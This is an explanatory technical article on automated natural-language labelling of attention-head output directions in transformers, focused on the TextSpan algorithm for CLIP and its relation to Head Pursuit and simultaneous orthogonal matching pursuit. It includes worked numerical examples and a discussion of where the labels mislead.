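# Automated natural-language labelling of directions in transformer attention heads

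## What an attention head writes, and what it means to label it

Automated labelling methods describe in ordinary words what an attention head, one small repeated part of a transformer, adds to the model's result. The transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models and many image models, and even a modest language model such as Mistral-7B has about a thousand heads. The methods start with a fixed pool of words or phrases and run the model on many inputs. They search the pool for the phrase that best accounts for how the head's output changes across inputs, remove whatever that phrase accounts for, and search again. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, published this procedure as TextSpan and applied it to the image half of the CLIP model. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head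 Pursuit*, applied it to language models.

### How a head computes its output

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or small patches of an image. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and every layer adds to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, in which several heads run in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

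A head first computes attention weights. For the token that it is updating, it gives every token within its reach a weight, and the weights sum to one. It then multiplies the vector of each of those tokens by two learned matrices, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output at position i is

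head output = Σ_j a_ij · x_j W_V W_O

where x_j is the residual stream at position j and a_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The weights change with every input, while the two matrices stay the same once training has ended.

Researchers say that a head "reads" from some tokens and "writes" to another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that these two steps are separable. The attention weights determine which tokens supply information, and the value and output matrices determine what part of that information moves and in what form it arrives. Two heads could therefore attend to the same tokens and write different things, which makes a map of attention weights a poor guide to a head's output. The value matrix also projects each vector into a much smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, before the output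 matrix expands it again, so a head's output stays within a low-dimensional subspace of the residual stream whatever the input.

### The final state as a sum

Because every part of the model only adds to the residual stream, the final state is a plain sum:

final state = initial token vector + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

Standard descriptions of the transformer join the heads' results end to end and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting this matrix into blocks, one per head, and letting each head add its own vector gives the same numbers. The model then applies one more linear map to the final state. Because that state is a sum and the map is linear, the map can be applied to each term separately. In CLIP's image encoder, the final vector of an extra "class token" becomes the representation of the whole image. In ViT-L, the model that Gandelsman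 and colleagues study most closely, each head's contribution to that representation is a vector of 768 numbers.

This share is the head's direct effect, which reaches the output by addition without passing through any later layer. Later layers also compute with what the head wrote, and the results are its indirect effect. The two can differ greatly. In the small language models of Elhage and colleagues, one first-layer head copies information about the preceding token into the current position. A second-layer head uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. The first head matters largely because the second uses what it wrote, and its direct effect reflects little of that importance.

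Gandelsman and colleagues set indirect effects aside and use mean ablation to find which direct effects matter. Mean ablation replaces a component's contribution with its average over a dataset, here the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Replacing the direct effects of all the MLPs together lowered classification accuracy from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L and from 70.22% to 67.04% in the smaller ViT-B-16. Replacing the direct effects of the attention layers also changed accuracy little until the replacement reached the last four layers, where accuracy fell drastically. They therefore label only the 64 heads in those four layers. The earlier layers may still matter through their influence on later layers, which the experiment left intact, but a label for the direct effect of an early head in CLIP would describe something with little effect on the result.

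In *Head Pursuit*, Basile and colleagues test their labels differently, by flipping the sign of a head's output while the model runs. This changes the head's direct and indirect effects together.

Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before the final linear map, most transformers subtract from the state the mean μ of its entries, divide by their standard deviation σ, and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β. Since σ depends on the whole vector, the division does not split into separate terms. The remedy is to run the model on an input, record μ and σ, and treat them as constants for that input. The operation then becomes

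LN(x) = (γ/σ) · x − (μγ/σ − β)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Gandelsman and colleagues absorb the factor γ/σ into the final matrix and divide the remaining term equally among the attention contributions. Elhage and colleagues observe that subtracting the mean is itself a linear operation, so that one could also do it term by term. The total is the same under both conventions, though a single head's share comes out slightly different. Some newer language models, Llama 2 among them, use a variant called RMSNorm that skips the subtraction and leaves only the scaling to deal with.

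So the sum holds exactly for every input. However, the shares are not perfectly independent, because σ depends on what all components wrote, so a head's measured contribution to one image depends slightly on the other components. The additional normalisations at the start of each layer don't break the sum, because they change what a head reads but not how its output is added.

### A table of outputs, and the directions in it

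To study one head, a researcher runs the model on K inputs, collects the head's output for each, and stacks these vectors as the rows of a matrix C. With CLIP, each image supplies one row. In a language model, the head produces an output at every token of a prompt, so in *Head Pursuit* Basile and colleagues average these outputs to get one row per prompt. Averaging is convenient, but it must dilute anything the head writes at only one or two positions.

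Reading C column by column would be useless. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The seventeenth number in a row therefore has no meaning of its own. Any meaning lies in directions, and working with directions takes two operations. The projection of an output c onto a direction r is the shadow that c casts on the line through r:

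proj(c) = (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) · r

Here ⟨c, r⟩ is the dot product of c and r, the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖r‖ is the length of r. When r has length one, the variance along r is the average squared difference between the K dot products and their mean.

For example, suppose that a head's outputs for four images are the two-dimensional vectors (10, 3), (10, −3), (11, 0) and (9, 0). These points form a diamond six units tall and two wide, centred 10 units to the right of the origin. The variance is 4.5 along the vertical and 0.5 along the horizontal, for a total of 5. In principal component analysis, the first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Here the first component is vertical and captures 90% of the variance, and the second is horizontal and captures the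 rest. A line at 45 degrees would capture half.

The largest thing in the toy data is the average, (10, 0), and the labelling of CLIP's heads ignores it. If the first two images show a red car and a blue car, the average moves both representations by the same amount and cannot help to tell them apart. Only the 3 and the −3 can. Gandelsman and colleagues accordingly subtract the average output before they measure anything. For a set T of text descriptions they define the explained variance as

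V(T) = (1/K) Σ_k ‖Proj_T(c_k − c_avg)‖²

where Proj_T projects onto the span of T, that is, onto everything one can reach by combining the directions in the set. Mean ablation follows the same reasoning, since it keeps a component's average and destroys its variation. One consequence is that the sample of inputs enters into the label. A head that responds to snow will show no variation along "snow" in a collection without winter photographs.

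The principal components of a head's output are the directions that explain the most variance, and standard linear algebra computes them directly. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, computed them for the heads of five large vision transformers on 80,000 ImageNet images. The first component explained around half of a head's variance in the early layers and around a tenth in the late ones, so the late heads, which dominate CLIP's direct effects, need many directions to describe them. But a principal component is only a list of numbers. Someone could look at the images that score highest and lowest on a component and guess what each group has in common, but this is slow and subjective. Naming directions automatically requires vectors that already stand for words. There is no direct solution for the best set of such vectors,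 so TextSpan picks them greedily, one at a time.

### Where text directions come from

OpenAI trained CLIP on images paired with descriptions, using one encoder for images and another for text, both of which output vectors in the same space. Training raises the cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the two lengths) between an image and its own description and lowers it for mismatched pairs. CLIP can therefore classify photographs without further training, by encoding a sentence such as "An image of a Chihuahua" for every class and picking the one closest to the image. For labelling heads, any sentence yields a text direction in the same space as the head outputs, and the dot product of that direction with a head's output indicates how far the head moves an image towards the sentence. The match between images and text is imperfect. Basile and colleagues note in their ResiDual study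 that the two encoders' vectors occupy clearly separate regions of the supposedly shared space, a well-known gap.

A language model's unembedding matrix can supply the text directions that CLIP gets from its text encoder. This last matrix has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's score for a token (the logit) is the dot product of the final state with that token's row. Moving the state in the direction of the row for "December" therefore raises that token's score. The dot product of the same row with a single head's output is the head's own contribution to the score, which Ferrando and colleagues call direct logit attribution. These text directions are cruder than CLIP's because each stands for a single word or word fragment, whereas CLIP accepts whole sentences. They also represent words as possible next tokens, which would make it hard to describe a head that registers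 some property of a text without promoting any related word.

The logit lens, the simplest use of the unembedding matrix, multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by this matrix and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can regard the result as the prediction the model would make if it skipped all later layers. The same multiplication works on the output of a single head, and *Head Pursuit* treats it as one step of its own procedure applied to one example. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens yields no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, and that even where it seems to work, the same feature may take a different form at different layers. For a head at any layer, the multiplication still gives the direct effect correctly, but it can mislead as a description of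 what later layers do with the head's output.

### Direction labels and head labels

In this literature, "label" can mean either a direction label, which is the text an algorithm attaches to one direction, or a head label, which is a single name for the whole head. In the work on CLIP, a person chose the head label after reading the direction labels. For head 11 of layer 22 in ViT-L, TextSpan's first five descriptions included "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" and "Image with a red color", and Gandelsman and colleagues named the head "Colors". For one head in Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden and Clinton, and the name beside them in *Head Pursuit* is "Politics".

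Both names are reasonable, but the second fits only if the reader ignores COVID or counts it as politics. For other lists, no name fits every item. The list for head 7 of layer 21 in ViT-L contains a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, a picture taken in Rwanda and a pen, and "small objects" would cover four of the five. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that not every head captures a single property of images. A direction label can be sound even when no head label is, because it requires only that the head's output vary along a certain direction, which one can check by measurement. A head label has to describe everything the head does, but it is based on the few descriptions at the top of a list.

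## The greedy procedure, step by step

TextSpan labels one head at a time. It takes the matrix C of the head's outputs for K images, a pool of M candidate texts, and the number m of texts to select. Gandelsman and colleagues used 3,498 sentences generated with ChatGPT and tried values of m from 10 to 60. The CLIP vectors of these sentences form the rows of a second matrix, R.

Before the search starts, the algorithm projects every row of R onto the span of C, the subspace that contains the head's outputs. In ViT-L this subspace has only about 64 of the 768 dimensions, and most of a typical sentence vector may lie outside it. Discarding the outside part changes no dot product between a sentence and an output, because that part is at right angles to every output. The projection matters later, when the algorithm subtracts directions from C, because subtracting one that lies partly outside the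 subspace would add to the outputs a component that the head never produces. Basile and colleagues, who restate TextSpan in an appendix to their ResiDual study, describe this step as a projection onto the first principal components of the outputs and treat it as preparation of the pool.

### The objective, and why no formula solves it

TextSpan looks for the set T of m texts with the largest explained variance V(T), which is the variance of the head's centred outputs that lies within the span of T.

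Basile and colleagues liken TextSpan to principal component analysis over a discrete set of vectors. Ordinary principal component analysis is easier because its directions can point anywhere. TextSpan must choose from fixed sentence vectors, so no formula gives the best set. The vectors also overlap, so the value of adding one sentence depends on which others are already in the set. The only way to be certain of the best set is to compare every possible set, and a pool of 3,498 sentences contains more than four quadrillion sets of five.

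The same problem arises outside neural network research. *A Fast Greedy Algorithm for Generalized Column Subset Selection* (Farahat, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2013) defines it as picking a few columns of one matrix that best approximate the span of another. In TextSpan, the sentence vectors are the columns to pick from, and the centred head outputs form the matrix to approximate. *Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2016) shows that the general problem is harder than maximum coverage, the problem of picking a few sets to cover as many items as possible. So unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm limited to the same number of columns as the best solution can guarantee more than about 63% of that solution's value on every input. The paper also reports that the greedy approach does much better than this in practice.

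Gandelsman and colleagues therefore settle for a greedy search, which takes the best-looking text at each step and never reconsiders. A small case shows what this can cost. Suppose a head's outputs vary independently along three axes, with variances 2, 1 and 0.1, and the pool holds three vectors:

- p = (0.71, 0.71, 0)
- q = (0.71, −0.71, 0)
- w = (0.89, 0, 0.45)

Alone, p and q each explain 1.5 units of variance, while w explains 1.62. The greedy search picks w first, and whichever vector it adds next, the pair explains only 2.53 units. Together, p and q would have explained 3.0 of the 3.1 units.

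### One round of the loop

TextSpan starts with an empty list of labels and an empty reconstruction C′, a matrix of zeros the same size as C. Each round then has five steps:

1. Multiply R by the transpose of C. Row j of the result D holds the K dot products of text j with the head outputs, and the variance of that row is the text's score.
2. Find the row j\* with the highest score and add its text to the list.
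3. Project every output onto the direction R[j\*] and add the results to C′.
4. Subtract the same projections from C.
5. Subtract from every row of R its own projection onto R[j\*].

Steps 4 and 5 are the removal step. For output k and text i they read

C[k] ← C[k] − (⟨C[k], R[j\*]⟩ / ‖R[j\*]‖²) · R[j\*]

R[i] ← R[i] − (⟨R[i], R[j\*]⟩ / ‖R[j\*]‖²) · R[j\*]

The loop runs m times. C and C′ always add up to the original outputs, so C′ holds the part that the labels chosen so far account for, and C holds the rest. Gandelsman and colleagues later measure how much of CLIP's accuracy such reconstructions preserve. An implementation needs to copy R[j\*] before step 5, because that step sets the row to zero, and updating the remaining rows would then require dividing by zero.

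The printed algorithm does not subtract the average output from C, although the objective requires centred outputs. This does not affect the scores, because subtracting the average would shift all the dot products in a row of D by the same amount, which leaves their variance unchanged.

The algorithm cleans R as well as C to keep every new direction at right angles to all earlier ones, so that each round explains variance that no earlier round has explained. Cleaning C alone would be enough to get the next scores right, because once C contains nothing along the chosen direction, a candidate's component along that direction can't affect its dot products. But if the next winner still had a component along the earlier direction, subtracting it from C would put back variation that the algorithm had already removed.

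The score differs slightly from the gain in explained variance, because TextSpan does not rescale the rows of R to a common length. For a text with current vector r,

score = ‖r‖² × (variance of the outputs along the direction of r)

TextSpan scores a text by multiplying its squared length by the variance along its direction, but only the variance measures how much the text would explain. A text with a squared length of 0.5 and a variance of 4 scores 2.0, while a text with a squared length of 0.2 and a variance of 9 scores 1.8. TextSpan picks the first, although the second would explain more than twice as much. If all sentence vectors start at length one, the squared length is the fraction of the sentence that lies inside the head's subspace and outside the directions already removed. TextSpan therefore favors texts that match a lot of variation and still have a large part left to match.

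Because the search never revises a choice, the lists are nested: the first five labels are the same whether m is 10 or 60.

### A worked example

Suppose a head produces the outputs (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) for four images. Their average is zero. The variance is 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical, for a total of 10. The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.96, 0.28) and "round" at (0, 1), all of length one. "Crimson" is close to "red", and "round" is at right angles to "red".

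| Candidate | Dot products, round 1 | Score | Vector after removing "red" | Dot products, round 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 9 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| crimson | 3.16, 2.60, −2.60, −3.16 | 8.37 | (0, 0.28) | 0.28, −0.28, 0.28, −0.28 | 0.078 |
| round | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 |

"Red" wins the first round and explains 9 of the 10 units. The algorithm then subtracts the horizontal part of every output and candidate word. The outputs shrink to (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and "crimson" shrinks to (0, 0.28). The score for "crimson" falls from 8.37 to 0.078, since nearly all of its first score came from its resemblance to "red". "Round" keeps its score of 1 and wins the second round, which leaves only zeros for a third.

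Without the removal step, the procedure would choose the two labels with the highest first scores, "red" and "crimson". Both describe the same variation, so no label would describe the difference in shape.

The example also shows why R must be cleaned. If "crimson" had been chosen in the second round with its original vector, subtracting the component along that vector from the output (0, 1) would have left (−0.27, 0.92). The −0.27 is new variation along "red", which the first round had already reduced to zero.

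### Different lists can explain the same variance

The pair "red" and "round" explains all 10 units of variance. So does the pair "red" and "crimson", because any two vectors that point in different directions span the whole plane, and explained variance depends only on the span. The two pairs therefore score equally on the measure TextSpan is designed to maximise, although the first describes a head that handles colour and shape and the second describes a head that handles only colour.

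A search that followed the objective exactly would not separate "crimson" and "round" either. *Greedy Column Subset Selection* explains that a new vector adds to the total only through its component perpendicular to the vectors already in the set, and that the length of this component does not matter. For "crimson" the component is (0, 0.28), which points the same way as "round", so each would add exactly 1 unit. TextSpan prefers "round" only because its score multiplies the gain by the squared length of the component, which is 0.078 for "crimson" and 1 for "round". This sensibly favours texts that are mostly new over near-synonyms. But the preference comes from the scoring rule, so a high explained variance does not support the choice of words.

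The same is true in higher dimensions. If a head's outputs span 64 dimensions, any 64 sentences whose projected vectors are linearly independent will explain all of its variance, whatever the sentences are about. Gandelsman and colleagues use 60 labels, which is close to that limit. The share of variance explained by the first few labels can distinguish a good set from an arbitrary one.

### A later label names more than the algorithm matched

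If "round" is removed from the example's pool, "red" still wins the first round, and "crimson" wins the second with a score of 0.078 because every other candidate has shrunk to zero. The resulting list, "red, crimson", explains all the variance. A reader would conclude that the head distinguishes shades of red, but the second direction is exactly vertical, the direction "round" stood for, and the head's output varies along it with shape. The algorithm chose "crimson" for the small part of it that is unrelated to "red", but the list shows the whole word.

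Every label after the first is open to this problem. The algorithm subtracts from each sentence vector whatever it shares with the earlier labels, then compares the remainder with the outputs. There may be no good words for that remainder. "Photo taken in Namib Desert" presumably shares something with every other sentence about landscapes, dry places, sand and Africa. If several of those were already chosen as labels, the remainder could be almost anything. Even the first label describes somewhat more than the part of the sentence vector that was matched, because the initial projection drops everything outside the head's subspace. A random direction would keep only about a twelfth of its squared length in that projection, though sentence vectors are not random and may keep more.

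Weak labels can be spotted while the algorithm runs. When a text is chosen, the squared length of R[j\*] divided by the original squared length of that sentence vector gives the fraction of the vector that took part in the match. In the example, this fraction is 100% for "red" and 7.8% for "crimson". However, TextSpan outputs only the chosen texts and the reconstructed outputs, and the tables of Gandelsman and colleagues list only the texts, so a reader cannot tell whether nearly all of a label's vector took part in the match or only a small remnant.

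### Variance has no sign

A vector and its opposite receive the same score, because reversing the sign of every dot product leaves the variance unchanged. Suppose a head produced (3, 1) and (3, −1) for pictures of blue cars and (−3, 1) and (−3, −1) for pictures of red ones. TextSpan would label the head "red", even though it pushes blue cars towards "red" and red cars away from it.

If the four outputs are shifted ten units to the left, to (−7, 1), (−7, −1), (−13, 1) and (−13, −1), every dot product with "red" becomes negative, so the head moves every image away from the word, some less strongly than others. Because the procedure subtracts the average, the scores are still 9, 8.37 and 1, and the list does not change. A direction label therefore identifies only the line along which a head's output moves. The dot products themselves show which images lie at which end of the line, and on which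 side of zero.

The sign of a remainder can also mislead. If "scarlet" at (0.96, −0.28) is added to the pool, the remainders of "crimson" and "scarlet" point in opposite directions after "red" is removed. Their scores tie at 0.078, so the choice between them would depend on the order of the rows in R.

For selected heads, Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the images whose outputs had the highest dot product with the head's first label, and these images matched the text. They did the same with the first ten labels of three heads drawn at random and report that the images fitted in most cases. If a head moved images away from its label, the top images should lack the property, so the heads they show appear to have the expected sign. For single images, they also found which of a head's 60 labels had the most positive and the most negative coefficient. A negative coefficient means that the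 head moves that image away from the text. For a picture of the Eiffel Tower and head 13 of layer 22, whose labels are places, the most positive label was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the image patches that contributed to it were those showing the tower. The printed lists omit the sign, but it is easy to recover for any given image.

### The labels of CLIP ViT-L

Gandelsman and colleagues publish the first five labels for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L (layers 20 to 23). In their notation, L22.H11 is head 11 of layer 22. The lists below are for three heads with a clear theme and one without.

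| Rank | L22.H11 ("Colors") | L22.H1 ("Shapes") | L23.H10 ("Counting") | L21.H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A charcoal gray color | A semicircular arch | Image with six subjects | Precise timekeeping mechanism |
| 2 | Sepia-toned photograph | An isosceles triangle | Image with four people | Image snapped in the Canadian lakes |
| 3 | Minimalist white backdrop | An oval | An image of the number 3 | An image of Andorra |
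| 4 | High-contrast black and white | Rectangular object | An image of the number 10 | Thrilling sports challenge |
| 5 | Image with a red color | A sphere | The number fifteen | Photo taken in Namib Desert |

The researchers chose the head labels in the column headings. TextSpan does not label heads, so *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) adds a separate labelling step.

The shape list is the clearest of the four. All five of its sentences, chosen from 3,498, name geometric forms, which would be very unlikely if the head had nothing to do with shape. The counting list is nearly as clear, but it mixes quantities with numerals. "Image with four people" describes how many people are in a picture, while "An image of the number 3" would fit a photograph of a house number. The head may respond to both, or CLIP's text encoder may place the two kinds of sentence close together, and the list alone isn't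 enough to tell which.

Four of the five labels under "Colors" (L22.H11) concern grey, sepia, white or black and white, and only the fifth names a vivid colour. The labels for L22.H10 begin with yellow, orange and cold green tones, and those for L21.H9 with blue, purple and pink. A person might reasonably call all three heads "colors", but L22.H11 looks more like one that separates colourless pictures from colourful ones. Since the variance has no sign, "A charcoal gray color" would be an equally natural first label for a head that responds strongly to vivid pictures and writes the opposite of grey for them.

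Some lists exhaust their theme before the fifth label. The first four labels of L22.H7 cover winter, spring, autumn and summer, and the fifth is "Posed shot". Once the algorithm has removed the four seasons from both matrices, little of any other season sentence can remain, so it has to pick something else. The fifth label may describe a real second role or a chance match with the remainder. Similarly, L23.H12 has polka dots, stripes, a checkered design and pointillism, followed by a photo taken in the Galápagos Islands. That outlier appears only in the full listing. The summary table in the same paper gives L23.H12 a different set of five labels, all textures, which the full listing assigns to L22.H0. Both heads seem to deal with patterns, so the name "Textures" still fits, but the summary table makes L23.H12 look more consistent than it is.

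Labels also recur across heads, so a single label does little to identify a head. "An image with dogs" is among the first five labels for six of the 64 heads and ranks first for three of them. It comes before soaring birds and swimming fish in L23.H14, and before a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and castle walls in L21.H4.

The labels also don't have to be good English, because CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for any string and TextSpan compares only the vectors. For example, the first label for both L20.H3 and L23.H0 is "Intrica wood carvingte", evidently a garbled "Intricate wood carving".

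In the late heads that Basile and colleagues measured, the first principal component captures only around a tenth of the variance. No single text direction can explain more than that, so the first five labels together can explain at most about half. In the worked example "red" alone explained 90%, but real late heads spread their variation over many more directions. A name based on five labels therefore leaves out at least half of what the typical late head does, and probably more.

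### Heads without a clear role

Three of the five labels for L21.H3 are places, but the first label, which the remainder problem affects least, is a timekeeping mechanism. "Location head" is a much better name for other heads, such as L21.H11, whose five labels are all places, from the Arizona desert to Seoul. Mixed lists are common in layer 20, where one head's labels are a police car, Laos, an alpine chalet, a small object and a desert sandstorm.

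Gandelsman and colleagues consider three explanations. The simplest is that some heads do not correspond to any coherent property. Nothing in CLIP's training requires each head to have a single function that people can name, and a head with several unrelated functions would produce a list like L21.H3's.

They also suggest that the pool may lack a description of the property. In each round, TextSpan returns the highest-scoring sentence, however poor the match, so a head that responds to something missing from the pool still receives a full list. One could check for this by comparing the variance along the first label with the variance along the first principal component, which is the most that any direction could explain. A large gap would mean that the head has a strong direction that no text in the pool matches well, while a small gap would make a missing description less likely, at least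 for that direction.

Their last suggestion is that some heads have a coherent role only in combination. CLIP adds the heads' outputs together, and the variance of a sum is not the sum of the variances:

Var(a + b) = Var(a) + Var(b) + 2 Cov(a, b)

Here a and b are the contributions of two heads along one direction, and the covariance Cov(a, b) is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Suppose a second head produces the outputs (3, −1), (3, 1), (−3, −1) and (−3, 1) for the four images of the worked example. TextSpan would give it the same labels as the first, "red" and "round". But the two heads always write opposite amounts along "round", which cancel, so their sum varies only along "red". The label "round" would therefore describe something in each head that never reaches the final representation. Finding such cases would require adding the outputs of several heads before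 running the algorithm, and 64 heads already give 2,016 pairs to try.

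## Why the procedure is a form of matching pursuit, and what that guarantees

TextSpan is closely related to matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced to signal processing in 1993 as a greedy way to approximate a signal by combining a few vectors from a large fixed dictionary. The relationship is useful because mathematicians have since worked out when such greedy searches succeed.

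Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, sets out the loop. All dictionary vectors have length one, and the residual r starts out equal to the signal. At each step the algorithm finds the vector φ with the largest absolute dot product with r, and then subtracts the projection:

r ← r − ⟨r, φ⟩ φ

If the dictionary vectors are all at right angles, matching pursuit gives the best possible approximation. If they overlap, it can converge slowly. Suppose the dictionary holds "red" at (1, 0) and "crimson" at (0.96, 0.28), and the head output is (3, 1). The algorithm picks "crimson" first, because its dot product with the output is 3.16, against 3 for "red". Subtracting the "crimson" component leaves (−0.03, 0.12). The algorithm then picks "red", which leaves (0, 0.12). This residual still has a component along "crimson", so the algorithm picks "crimson" again, which reintroduces a small component along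 "red". Each further pair of steps shortens the residual by less than 8%, although a combination of the two vectors could express the output exactly.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) fixes this by refitting the coefficients of all the chosen vectors with least squares after each choice, which gives the best approximation the chosen set allows. In the example, it finishes after two steps with −0.43 × red + 3.57 × crimson, which equals (3, 1). After each refit, the residual is at right angles to every chosen vector, so OMP never picks the same vector twice.

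The refitted coefficients are easy to misread. The output (3, 1) points strongly towards "red", yet the coefficient of "red" is negative because "crimson" already contributes more red than the output contains. The plain dot product with "red", which is 3, better measures how far the output points towards that word.

### One set of words for many outputs

A head produces one output per image, and its labels have to serve for all of them. Tropp, Gilbert and Strauss (2005), in *Algorithms for Simultaneous Sparse Approximation Part I*, extended OMP to this case. Their algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), uses the same dictionary vectors for every signal but lets the coefficients differ. Let C₀ be the matrix of original outputs, C what remains of it, and R the matrix of candidate texts. Each round picks the row j with the largest value of

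Σ_k |⟨C[k], R[j]⟩|

and adds it to the list S of chosen rows. The refit then finds the coefficient matrix W that minimises the squared error of C₀ ≈ W R[S], and the new residual is

C = C₀ − W R[S] = C₀ − C₀ R[S]ᵀ (R[S] R[S]ᵀ)⁻¹ R[S]

The long expression subtracts from each output its projection onto the span of the chosen texts.

Tropp and colleagues chose the sum of absolute dot products to find a vector that contributes a lot to every signal. They expect it to work best when the same few vectors suit all the signals, and note that another rule may be preferable when different signals need different vectors. A head that responds to colour in some images and to location in others would be an example of the second case.

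They also say the procedure can stop after a fixed number of rounds, when the residual is small enough, or when no candidate's total correlation with the residual reaches a threshold. TextSpan uses a fixed number of rounds, so it always returns a full list. With a threshold, the list for L22.H7 might have ended after the four seasons instead of continuing to "Posed shot".

### Why cleaning the pool replaces the refit

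In the appendix to ResiDual, Basile and colleagues prove that TextSpan and SOMP choose the same texts and leave the same residual if they start from the same pool and use the same score. The two methods get there by different steps. SOMP keeps the pool fixed and refits all its coefficients in every round, whereas TextSpan never refits but removes the chosen direction from every remaining candidate.

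The proof goes round by round. Suppose the two algorithms have made the same choices so far and hold the same residual C. Any candidate d in the original pool splits into a part d∥ inside the span of the chosen texts and a part d⊥ at right angles to it. SOMP scores d, while TextSpan has already removed d∥ and scores d⊥. But the removal step has left nothing in C along the chosen texts, so for every row c of C

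⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨c, d∥⟩ + ⟨c, d⊥⟩ = ⟨c, d⊥⟩

All the dot products agree, and the same text wins under both algorithms.

SOMP and TextSpan also subtract the same thing from the outputs. SOMP removes the outputs' projection onto the whole span of the chosen texts, while TextSpan removes only the projection onto the newest remainder at each step. The totals match because TextSpan removes each chosen direction from the pool, which makes the remainders perpendicular to one another, and projections onto perpendicular directions add up to the projection onto their span. For example, after choosing "red" and "crimson", both methods reconstruct (3, 1). TextSpan uses 3 units along the horizontal and 1 along the vertical, while SOMP uses coefficients of −0.43 for "red" and 3.57 for "crimson".

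After each pick, TextSpan removes the chosen direction from both the head's outputs and the pool of candidate descriptions. Removing it from the pool serves the same purpose as the least-squares refit in orthogonal matching pursuit. If TextSpan removed it only from the outputs, it would be plain matching pursuit applied to many signals, and it could pick the same description, such as "crimson", twice.

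### Differences that can change the labels

Basile and colleagues describe TextSpan as SOMP with light modifications. That describes the algorithm fairly, but the modifications can change which words a reader sees.

The most important difference is the score. TextSpan uses variance, which gives extra weight to large deviations from the mean, so it tends to favour strong effects in a few images. SOMP adds up absolute values, so it tends to favour moderate effects in many images. Suppose that along "snow" a head writes 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, and that along "indoors" it writes 2 for half of the images and −2 for the other half. The variance is 9 for "snow" and 4 for "indoors", so TextSpan picks "snow". Over ten images, the absolute values add up to 10 for "snow" and 20 for "indoors", so SOMP picks "indoors".

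A sum of absolute values also includes the head's average output, which variance ignores. For the outputs (10, 3), (10, −3), (11, 0) and (9, 0), variance is greater along the vertical axis, but the absolute values add up to 6 along the vertical and 40 along the horizontal. SOMP would therefore first label what the head writes for every image. Subtracting the average beforehand prevents this. The SOMP equations in Basile and colleagues' *Head Pursuit* do not include this step.

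Tropp and colleagues require every dictionary vector to have length one. TextSpan's initial projection shortens the sentence vectors by different amounts, which favours sentences that lie mostly inside the head's subspace. Rescaling them to length one would remove this advantage, but it would also promote sentences that lie almost entirely outside the subspace. The rows of a language model's unembedding matrix differ in length even before projection. Doubling the length of a row doubles its SOMP score and quadruples its variance score, regardless of what the token means.

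The gain in explained variance is TextSpan's score divided by the squared length of the candidate's current remainder, so it equals neither score. In the second step of the earlier example, "crimson" and "round" would tie on gain. If "round" pointed slightly into a third dimension in which the outputs don't vary, say at (0, 0.99, 0.14), its gain would drop to 0.98 and a search by gain would wrongly choose "crimson". Choosing by gain gives the largest increase in explained variance at each step, but loses TextSpan's protection against near-synonyms.

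### When a greedy search finds the right words

Suppose a head's outputs really are combinations of k texts in the pool. Tropp gives a condition under which OMP is certain to find them. It uses the mutual coherence μ of the pool, the largest absolute cosine between two different candidates:

μ × (2k − 1) < 1

For five labels μ must stay below 1/9, or about 0.11, and for ten labels below 1/19.

If every choice so far is correct, the residual lies in the span of the k correct texts. Any other candidate's dot products with the residual are then weighted sums of the correct texts' dot products with it. If the absolute weights add up to less than one, that candidate can't outscore the best correct text, so the next choice is also correct. Low coherence guarantees that the weights stay below this limit for every possible set of k texts. The argument holds for one signal or many, and for both TextSpan's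 score and SOMP's, as long as the candidates have length one.

A pool with near-synonyms fails the condition. "Red" and "crimson" have a cosine of 0.96, so the guarantee covers only one label. Tropp also defines a finer measure, cumulative coherence, which sums the cosines between one candidate and several others, since a single extreme pair can misrepresent a dictionary. It doesn't help here, because one pair at 0.96 is enough to violate the corresponding condition for two labels.

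Removing the synonyms wouldn't be enough either. Tropp quotes a lower limit on the coherence of N vectors in d dimensions:

μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

For the 3,498 sentences of the CLIP pool in a head's subspace of about 64 dimensions, the limit is 0.124, which is above 1/9. So no pool of that size, whatever its wording, can satisfy the condition for five labels in a single head, though one could satisfy it for four.

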